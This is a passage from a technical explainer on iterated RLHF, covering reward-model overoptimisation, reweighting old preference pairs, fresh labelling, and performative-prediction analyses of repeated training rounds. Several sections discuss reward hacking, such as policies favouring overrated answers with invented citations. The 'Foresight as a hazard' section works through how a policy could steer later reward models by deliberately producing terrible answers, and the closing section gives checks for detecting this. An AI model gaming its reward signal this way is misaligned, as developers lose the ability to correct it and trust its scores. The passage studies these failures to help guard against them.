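The effective sample size falls faster for pairs than for single responses because each pair's weight is a product of two ratios. The thousand old pairs are equivalent to about 105 fresh ones after one round and less than one after two rounds. For any policy, the effective sample size as a fraction of the original can't exceed $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy.

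| KL from start (nats) | Most that 10,000 old pairs can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,679 |
| 1 | 1,353 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.5 |

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama prove an error bound with the same weakness. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight but, for typical reward models, shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. Offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight therefore takes about a hundred times as many pairs.

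Reweighting also can't supply a response that the dataset lacks, because a weight has no effect on a pair that nobody collected.

### What the experiments found

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama work in stages. In each stage, they train a reward model on the weighted pairs and then train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses. Before the next stage, they make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset PPO's optimiser and value network, which estimates expected reward.

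The main test was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia 1B, a small language model. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the win rate against the reference summaries across three random seeds.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% ± 4.5 |
| DPO | 43.7% ± 0.7 |
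| PPO | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| Reweighting, two stages | 71.4% ± 2.9 |
| Reweighting, three stages | 73.6% ± 1.7 |

The PPO runs and the three-stage runs each used 300,000 sampled responses, so the improvement did not come from longer policy training. The full procedure took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, and PPO took 549. In a separate run with one seed, the win rate was 74.4 per cent after four stages and 74.9 per cent after five.

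The method also beat PPO with larger models and on a chat task, though the chat margins were only about 3 to 4 points. Each of these comparisons used one seed. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the method's win rate with three stages was 70.4 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for PPO.

### Whether the weights explain the gains

The procedure clearly improved on PPO in these tests, but the weights are unlikely to be the main reason. To limit noise, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama replaced each weight $w$ with

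$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

Each pair's weight is the new policy's probability of producing it divided by the old policy's, capped at 10 and raised to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 1.002, so a pair that the new policy is a million times as likely to produce counts only 0.2 per cent more than it would without weighting. A pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to produce counts 1.4 per cent less. The reward model in each later stage was thus trained on almost the same objective as the original one.

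Larger weights did not help consistently either. Without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent after two stages, compared with 64.4 per cent for PPO. If the correction caused the gain, the win rate should change in some regular way as the exponent grows. Each figure comes from a single run, so noise could hide a small effect.

An ablation, which adds parts of the method one at a time, points to the KL reference instead.

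| Version (one seed) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimiser and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the full method. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, from combining the changes, or from training a second reward model whose random errors differ from the first one's. Separating these explanations would require a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps everything else the same, which the ablation did not include.

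The 2026 paper by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, an overlapping team, strengthens the case for the KL reference. They moved the reference at regular intervals without retraining the reward model. On the same summarising task, this raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. It also added 8 points for Pythia 2.8B and 16 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but made no real difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

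According to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, moving the reference should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. But when the researchers tried a range of fixed penalties with Pythia 1B, none worked as well as moving the reference. The formula describes a policy that has reached the optimum, and the route training takes may matter for one that hasn't. Within each interval, the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs fell once the reward had levelled off, even though the reward model's weights were frozen. The researchers attribute this to longer training moving the policy into flatter regions where the reward model happens to be more accurate.

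This is good evidence that where a policy settles affects how well a frozen reward model works. But moving the reference is not a safeguard, because nothing then limits the policy's total distance from the original, as in the second round of the drug example.

The importance weights may still be useful in other settings. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used them in full on a two-dimensional toy problem with a deliberately tiny reward model. The policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. The reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, so the problem meets the argument's main condition.

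### Collecting new labels

New labels remove the need for weights, but it matters a lot when the developer collects them. In the drug example, with a budget of 3,000 labels, about five compare B with C if all the labeled pairs come from the starting policy, compared with about 84 if half come from the round-one policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces iterated RLHF to a 2022 project to train a helpful and harmless chat assistant. The project's researchers found that their reward models became poorly calibrated at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring examples. They generated new responses with their best policies, collected comparisons from labellers, added these to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

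A further experiment tested whether the benefit came only from having more labels. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models, and another on a dataset of the same size split evenly among early models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies. Labellers preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is the strongest evidence here that the source of the labelled responses matters as well as the number of labels.

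They worried mainly that RLHF lowers a policy's entropy, so each new dataset could be less varied than the last. In the drug example, 497 of every 1,000 pairs contain two different answers after one round of training. After three rounds only 63 do, and the labeller sees two versions of C in nearly all the rest. The 2022 project partly addressed this by collecting responses from several checkpoints and rounds at once.

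Meta collected preference data in weekly batches for its open-weight chat model Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that reward models generally became more accurate with more data and more parameters, with no sign yet of levelling off. On test sets built from the chat model's own outputs, Meta's reward models were more accurate than the others it tested. But only Meta's had trained on data from the same collection, so the comparison doesn't show how much using recent labels helped.

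More recently, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) described 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each development cycle used new conversations and labels. In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

Several of their precautions would be useful elsewhere. They discarded pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward those features. They drew some alternative responses from a pool of different policies, which helps keep the pairs varied. They also used one kind of reward model for training and added a second kind for choosing between versions, which makes it easier to notice a policy that exploits the first. However, the trials did not compare this process with a frozen reward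 model, and people may talk longer to a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its answers.

New labels correct only the mistakes that labellers can recognise. If labellers don't look up the citations in response C, they will keep preferring it, and each new batch will reinforce the reward model's error.

### How to run repeated rounds

A developer who repeats RLHF has to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared the options in a simulation with the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

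1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. A new reward model trains on the new pairs alone, on all pairs so far, or on a sample from all rounds that keeps the dataset the same size.
3. The developer uses the newest reward model alone or combines it with earlier ones.
4. Policy training starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from a point between earlier policies, found by averaging their weights.

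Pooling the pairs from all rounds and restarting from the fine-tuned model worked best. With a single round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, every way of combining the data kept the score positive at that distance, provided the policy restarted each round. Pooling's advantage was clearest between about 50 and 200 nats. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

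Pooling may do better partly because it uses more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many pairs as the alternatives. That is still a reason to keep old labels if the developer has already paid for them. Old pairs also preserve comparisons that the new policy rarely produces. In the drug example, a thousand pairs from the starting policy include 162 comparisons of A with B, compared with 38 in a thousand pairs from the round-two policy.

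At the smaller size, combining reward models worked less well than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round, but both methods require the developer to run every past reward model during policy training.

Continuing from the latest policy often failed. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging weights with earlier policies led to steady improvement, but did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most.

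The drug example shows why a better reward model may not be enough. Suppose that after two rounds the developer has a perfect reward model, with scores of 0, 1 and −1, and trains with $\beta = 1$.

| Starting point and KL reference | A | B | C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 78.4% | 21.3% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| Round-two policy | 21.5% | 43.1% | 35.4% | 0.08 |

If training continues from the round-two policy, more than a third of responses still contain invented citations, because the KL penalty now discourages the policy from changing this behavior. Restarting removes nearly all of the invented citations but also discards some of what the policy had learned about giving B.

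Wolf and colleagues ran most configurations with eight random seeds, which is more than most work of this kind uses. But their models were very small, and their KL penalty of 0.0001 was so weak that policies could drift hundreds of nats. A developer with a larger reward model and a stronger penalty may have more success continuing from the latest policy.

### Replacing the labellers

Some researchers try to update the reward model on new responses without paying for labels. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that each update improves the policy. For each prompt, they take one response from before the update and one from after it, label the newer response as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs. They discard a pair if the old reward model scores the newer response much lower.

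Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 54.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 23.1 per cent before training. Online DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2 per cent, even though it used more of the prompts for policy training.

The labels contain less new information than this result might suggest. If the update reaches the exact optimum under a KL penalty, then among pairs that contain one C and one A, the newer policy wrote C with probability

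$$\frac{\pi^*(C)\,\pi_0(A)}{\pi^*(C)\,\pi_0(A)+\pi^*(A)\,\pi_0(C)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(C)-r(A)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the old reward model's score. In the drug example this is 95 per cent, exactly what the old reward model would have predicted. Retraining on these labels would reproduce its scores, including the mistake about C. Real training falls short of the optimum and one prompt affects another, so the method can still improve a reward model that is mostly right. It has no independent way to find out that the reward model is wrong.

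Another label-free method samples ten responses to each prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats a response from the largest group as the preferred one. When Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested it on summarising with Pythia 1B, its average win rate was 57.1 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for ordinary PPO. If a policy mostly invents citations, the method would treat an answer with invented citations as the preferred one.

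### Choosing a remedy

Even a developer who can't afford labels for training the reward model needs some for checking it. The checkpoint test described earlier takes about 385 labels per KL band. Without it, the developer won't see any of the warning signs that depend on human judgment.

| Labels available for training | KL from start | What to try | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small, with the same prompts as the labelled data | Frozen reward model with a KL penalty | The score keeps rising, but labellers no longer prefer later checkpoints |
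| None | Up to about 1 nat | Reweighted old pairs | A few pairs carry most of the weight, or equal weights work just as well |
| None | Larger | Gradient regularisation, or moving the KL reference, with frequent checks | KL from the original policy keeps growing while labellers' preference for the new policy falls |
| About a thousand per round | Any | New pairs from the latest policy, pooled with the old ones, and a restart from the fine-tuned model | The new reward model is no more accurate than the old one on the latest outputs |
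| A steady supply | Any | The same procedure, with responses from several checkpoints | Most new pairs contain equivalent responses, or another round brings no measurable gain |

The limit of 1 nat is based on the effective sample size, which beyond that limit is less than 14 per cent of the number of old pairs. A developer can calculate the effective sample size from the policies' probabilities before deciding whether to reweight. The other rows have no universal limit.

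A developer who can afford new labels should collect the first batch before the policy has changed much. Early labels cost no more than late ones, and the policy's responses are still varied enough to compare. If the developer finds that quality has already fallen, they should stop policy training, label pairs of responses from both the failing checkpoint and an earlier good one, train a new reward model with those labels, and restart policy training from the fine-tuned model.

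## Judging whether repeated rounds of training settle or go wrong

When a developer repeats the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and policy training, each new reward model changes the policy, which changes the data for the next reward model. The developer needs to know whether these changes will shrink until another round makes no difference, swing back and forth, or make the policy's answers worse each time. Researchers outside RLHF have studied such loops under the name performative prediction.

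### Stable points and optimal points

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges more interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on that data:

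$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

The parameters now appear both inside the brackets and in the distribution. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, so that retraining on that data returns the same model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

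A model is performatively optimal if it minimises $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$ itself, counting its own effect on the data.

A coin-flipping example from the same paper, recast here as a loan forecast, shows that the two can differ. A bank has equal numbers of risky and safe applicants. Before it makes any forecasts, 60 per cent of the risky group and 40 per cent of the safe group default. The bank forecasts a default rate of $0.5+\theta$ for the risky group and $0.5-\theta$ for the safe group, and sets interest rates to match. This changes the true default rates to $0.6+0.2\theta$ for the risky group and $0.4-0.2\theta$ for the safe group.

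The first model forecasts 60 per cent for the risky group, and 62 per cent then default. The next model forecasts 62 per cent, which raises defaults to 62.4 per cent, and the process settles at the stable point of 62.5 per cent, where $\theta = 0.125$. With squared error, the performative risk is $0.25 - 0.2\theta + 0.6\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.167$. The optimal model forecasts 66.7 per cent, but only 63.3 per cent default. Its loss is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 against 0.2344) because extreme forecasts push default rates away from 50 per cent, which makes defaults easier to predict. The model is optimal only in terms of this loss, and risky borrowers are worse off under it.

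### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters, measured by earth mover's distance (how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other). Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ a bound on how quickly its gradient changes. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges whenever

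$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In the bank example the distance shrinks to a fifth in each round.

If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists.

The theorem has limited practical use for text. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample result requires $\varepsilon < \gamma/2\beta$ and a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. The same researchers show that stable and optimal points are close together when $\varepsilon$ is small and the loss is well behaved, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the point with the highest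 performative risk.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Including the earlier data also sped up convergence in the paper's benchmark tests.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to policies that change their own rewards and the rules of their environment. In its example, a policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. Action $a$ earns $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$. Always taking $b$ is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Taking $a$ a quarter of the time earns $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, because occasionally taking $a$ raises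 the reward for $b$. But that policy isn't stable, because a learner that treats the resulting rewards as fixed will switch to always taking $b$.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a strong enough penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on concentrating visits in a few states and actions. The required strength is

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

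where $S$ is the number of states, $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how strongly the rewards and the environment's rules respond to the policy. With 100 states, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_r = 0.01$ and fixed rules, $\lambda$ has to exceed 24 billion. A penalty of that size would swamp any ordinary reward. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so weaker penalties may work, but the theorem can't tell a developer which ones.

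When the learner has only samples from its current policy, convergence also depends on coverage. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) assume bounded coverage to prove convergence to a stable policy for much larger state spaces. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the earlier work it reviews uses repeated retraining to find a stable policy, which may not be optimal.

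### Iterated RLHF as a performative loop

In iterated RLHF, the environment's rules stay fixed for single-turn answers, but the reward function changes with the policy. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the reward model that would be trained on its own answers.

The example about a drug's side effects shows how much the KL penalty can matter. Suppose again that the reward model can measure only length, so it scores the short answer (A) 0, the fuller answer (B) $s$ and the answer with invented citations (C) $2s$. The true scores are 0, 1 and −1. Labels are unlimited and follow the true preference probabilities. In every round, the developer fits $s$, then trains a policy from the original starting point. The table gives the share of responses that are C.

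| KL penalty $\beta$ and reward-model data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, newest pairs only | 2.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.25, newest pairs only | 26% | 0.1% | 69% | under 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.25, all pairs so far | 26% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

As before, the labels favour longer answers when the policy mostly gives A and shorter ones when C is common, so the reward model swings back and forth. A strong penalty damps these swings, but with the weaker penalty they grow until the policy alternates between giving C about 83 per cent of the time and giving A almost every time.

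Pooling equal numbers of pairs from all rounds stops the swings after one bad round. The share of C then rises slowly towards a stable value of about 4 per cent. A reward model that could score each answer separately would never swing.

A stable result can also be mediocre. With $\beta = 1$, the stable policy has an average true quality of 0.10, but fixing $s$ at about 1.2 would raise that to 0.14. Retraining never settles at that value of $s$, because training on labels for the answers it produces leads to a smaller $s$.

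### Which errors fresh labels can correct

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a learning system changing the distribution of its own inputs. Casper and colleagues apply the term to training the reward model and the policy together on the policy's own samples. They predict that features with overestimated rewards will gradually spread through the feedback data, while features with underestimated rewards will disappear. Errors could then build up, and they would be hard to correct through feedback once the policy no longer produces varied answers.

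One of the two kinds of error is easier to correct than the other. In the original version of the drug example, the reward model gives C a score of 3 when its true score is −1. About 20 of 1,000 pairs from the starting policy compare C with another answer, but after one round of training, 254 do. The inflated score makes the policy produce C more often, which supplies the comparisons needed to correct the score, provided the labellers check the citations and the reward model can represent the correction.

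Now suppose the reward model scores A and C correctly but gives B, the best answer, −3 instead of 1. Of every 1,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy, 164 compare B with another answer. After one round of training, only 10 do. If those 10 labels don't correct the error and the developer trains again from the new policy, only about one pair in 2,000 will compare B with another answer. Labelling more of the latest policy's answers would hardly help, and wouldn't help at all with a good answer that the policy has stopped giving.

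Underestimated features therefore disappear from new data, but a developer who keeps the old pairs still has the 164 early comparisons. Overestimated features spread until the next set of labels arrives. After that, they may keep spreading, depending on whether labellers can see the fault and whether the reward model has the capacity to learn it.

### How today's answers change tomorrow's scores

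Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining itself can make matters worse, because standard policy training ignores its effect on the next reward model. They treat the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, moves first by producing data. The reward model responds with the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimise its loss $\mathcal{L}$ on those data. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, the policy's full objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

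$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

PPO and similar methods treat the reward model as fixed during each round, so they use only the usual policy gradient. They leave out the steering term, which measures how a change in the policy would affect the policy's score by changing the next reward model.

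To calculate the steering term, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how much a model's parameters would shift if training gave one example slightly more weight. Following the full gradient is then the same as ordinary policy training with an adjusted reward for each response:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \bar g^{\top} I(x,y), \qquad I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

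Here $\bar g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to $\phi$, averaged over the policy's own responses. The reward model's loss on one response is $\ell$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's total loss. The derivation assumes that the total loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction.

Gauthier and colleagues think that without the steering term, the policy moves into regions where the reward model overestimates quality, and retraining on the resulting data reinforces the errors. They call this "alignment collapse." In their appendix, they describe a slightly different process, in which retraining corrects the error but the policy has by then moved on to another. This second account fits the drug example better, since honest labels on an overrated answer normally lower its score.

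They also analyse a simple case exactly. An answer is a list of numbers, the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them, and the policy always gives the best answer for the current weights. Every new answer then lies on the same line as the initial weights, so retraining can scale all the weights by a common factor but can't change their ratios. The process converges to an answer that overshoots the best point on that line. If the true optimum lies off the line, the error persists because the policy never samples the answers whose labels would reveal it.

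### What happened when they added the missing term

Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify the steering term in two ways. The relaxed version asks how training on a response would change that response's own score. With squared-error loss and true quality $U$, it adds a multiple of

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

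to the reward. This lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones, but the developer needs to know $U$. The lookahead version avoids this by using the change in the response's score between the last two reward models. If the score has just fallen, the method assumes that it was too high and subtracts a bit more.

In a simulation where each answer was a list of ten numbers, standard training drifted away from the best answer, while training with the relaxed term converged to it. Standard training ended far from the best answer when the reward model was small (two layers of 32 units), but the problem largely disappeared with two layers of 256 units. Keeping all past data also let standard training approach the best answer, but enlarging the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 didn't consistently help.

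In the language-model test, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained for 500 steps. At each step the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, and the method chose one and trained the policy on it. The reward model was a smaller language model with only its last layer trained. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct stood in for human judgment. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

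| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed version, with oracle help | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead version, without it | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The evidence for the lookahead version is weak. Almost half its comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 52.5 per cent. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training runs used a single random seed, so the test accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the randomness of training.

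The relaxed version's result is clearer, but it may not be due to foresight. The frozen model was a copy of the policy's starting model, and it rated an answer by the probability it assigned to the text. Oracle help therefore favoured answers that the starting model was likely to write, much as a KL penalty does. One could separate the two explanations by adding the frozen model's rating directly to the standard method's score. None of the reported comparisons includes the starting model, so the test doesn't show that standard training made the language model worse.

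Training only the last layer also makes the reward model's loss convex, which suits the theory but differs from ordinary practice. In the simulation, where the whole reward model was trainable, the curvature assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints that Gauthier and colleagues examined.

### Why another experiment found improvement

In the four-round simulation described in the previous section, Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed over the rounds. This seems to contradict the idea that retraining leads to collapse, but the two set-ups differ in several ways.

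| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, language-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4, with 1,000 new pairs each | 500 steps, with one new pair each |
| Reward-model data | All pairs so far, in the best runs | The newest pairs |
| Reward model | A new one each round | The same one throughout, last layer only |
| Policy | Restarts each round, in the best runs | Continues from the latest version |
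| Measure of success | Gold reward model | Another language model's comparisons |

Where the set-ups overlap, the results mostly agree. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling old data, and keeping all past data largely solved the problem in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation. Data retention, restarts and reward-model capacity are therefore the most likely explanations for the difference. A direct test would vary each one separately while keeping the policy, labels and gold model the same.

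Joint training can also work when a signal from outside the loop keeps the reward model from drifting. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a reward model together on tasks whose final outcome a program could check. For an agent in a text-based game, retraining the reward model raised the policy's success rate on familiar tasks from 51.1 to 55.6 per cent, and the reward model's accuracy on individual steps from 47.0 to 52.4 per cent.

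The formula for each step's quality explains why the training loop stayed tied to outcomes. It adds the outcome, +1 or −1, to the average of the reward model's scores, which also lies between −1 and +1. The scores can therefore cancel the outcome but can't reverse it, even when they all disagree with it. But this also means that a good step in a failed run counts as neutral at best. This protection isn't available for open-ended advice, where no program can check the outcome.

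### Foresight as a hazard and as a safeguard

Gauthier and colleagues want policy training to account for its effect on future data, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike treat an incentive to change one's own future data as a hazard and propose tests to detect it. The bank example shows why they might worry, since the optimal model got a lower loss by causing more high-risk applicants to default.

The formula for the adjusted reward supports both positions. With squared-error loss, the exact steering term for a response is

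$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,k(x,y), \qquad k(x,y) = \bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r(x,y)$$

The sign of the factor $k$ shows whether raising this response's score would also raise the policy's average score. If $k$ is positive, the term corrects errors by penalising overrated responses and rewarding underrated ones. If $k$ is negative, the signs reverse, and the policy earns a bonus for an overrated response because labels that lower that response's score raise the scores of the policy's other responses.

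For example, suppose a reward model scores long answers $s$ and short answers $-s$. The policy writes long answers 90 per cent of the time and short answers the rest of the time. The long answers have a true quality of 0.5 and the short answers −0.5. The reward model learns $s = 0.5$, which is exactly right for everything the policy currently writes.

The policy could also write a terrible short answer with a true quality of −3. The reward model would score it −0.5, which is 2.5 too high. Here $\bar g$ is 0.8, $H$ is 1 and the gradient for a short answer is −1, so $k = -0.8$ and the steering term is +2.0. The terrible answer's adjusted reward is 1.5, three times that of an ordinary long answer.

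If the policy replaced a tenth of its responses with terrible short answers, the next reward model would learn from honest labels to penalize short answers more, and $s$ would rise to 0.75. A developer who tracked only the average score would see it go up from 0.40 to 0.47, while the policy's true quality fell from 0.40 to 0.06.

The relaxed version avoids this problem because it replaces $k$ with a square, which can't be negative. At full strength it would give the terrible answer an adjusted reward of −3, its true quality. But the language-model test used pairs of responses, for which the multiplier is $\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2 - \nabla_\phi r(y)\cdot\nabla_\phi r(y')$, where $y'$ is the response compared with $y$. This multiplier can be negative.

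Both effects appear in the paper by Gauthier and colleagues. They describe a policy that follows the full gradient as "naturally self-correcting", but also write that samples that cause the reward model to overrate them receive "a positive implicit bonus". They suggest that causing such overrating could be an optimal strategy for a policy able to steer the reward model. Their safeguard is therefore better understood as a correction for scoring errors than as foresight in general. The correction also depends on the quality of its labels. If labellers approve of invented citations, $U$ is high for answer C, and the correction will favour C whenever the reward model scores it lower than the labellers would.

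Within a round, standard policy training does not reward a policy for using its data to steer later reward models, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike consider an advantage. A developer can accidentally restore this incentive, for example by doing many multi-round training runs and keeping the one with the highest final score. This favours policies whose data happened to produce reward models that give high scores.

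### What to monitor from round to round

To see whether the process is settling, the developer can keep a fixed set of response pairs, score them with each new reward model, and measure how much the score differences change. In the length example with $\beta = 1$, the successive changes in $s$ are −0.19, +0.075 and −0.029, each about 40 per cent as large as the one before. With $\beta = 0.25$ the changes grow, from −0.82 to +1.15 to −1.78. Changes that grow and alternate in sign are a reason to pool old data or strengthen the KL penalty. The developer can estimate how much change is only noise by training two reward models on the same data with different random seeds and comparing their score differences.

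Training can settle on a poor policy, so labellers should compare each round's policy with the starting policy as well as with the previous round's.

The developer should also count how many new comparisons include each important kind of response. If a kind becomes rare, the next batch can include examples from older policies or from forced prefixes. Some of these should be responses that the current reward model scores low, because the latest policy will seldom produce the responses needed to show that such scores are too low.

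Casper and colleagues suggest two signals that need no new labels: the KL divergence from the starting policy and the disagreement among several reward models. Rising disagreement on the latest responses is a good reason to collect labels early. Agreement is weaker evidence, since reward models trained on the same pairs can make the same mistake. Rounds that are too short waste information in the labels, while rounds that are too long let the policy reach responses on which the reward model is unreliable.

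To check for steering, the developer can retrain the newest reward model without the worst-rated tenth of the latest responses, then rescore the rest. In the example with terrible short answers, the score of an ordinary long answer would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. A drop like this can happen without steering, because reward models normally learn from bad examples. There is more reason to suspect steering if very poor responses are growing more common from round to round while the scores of the other responses keep rising.
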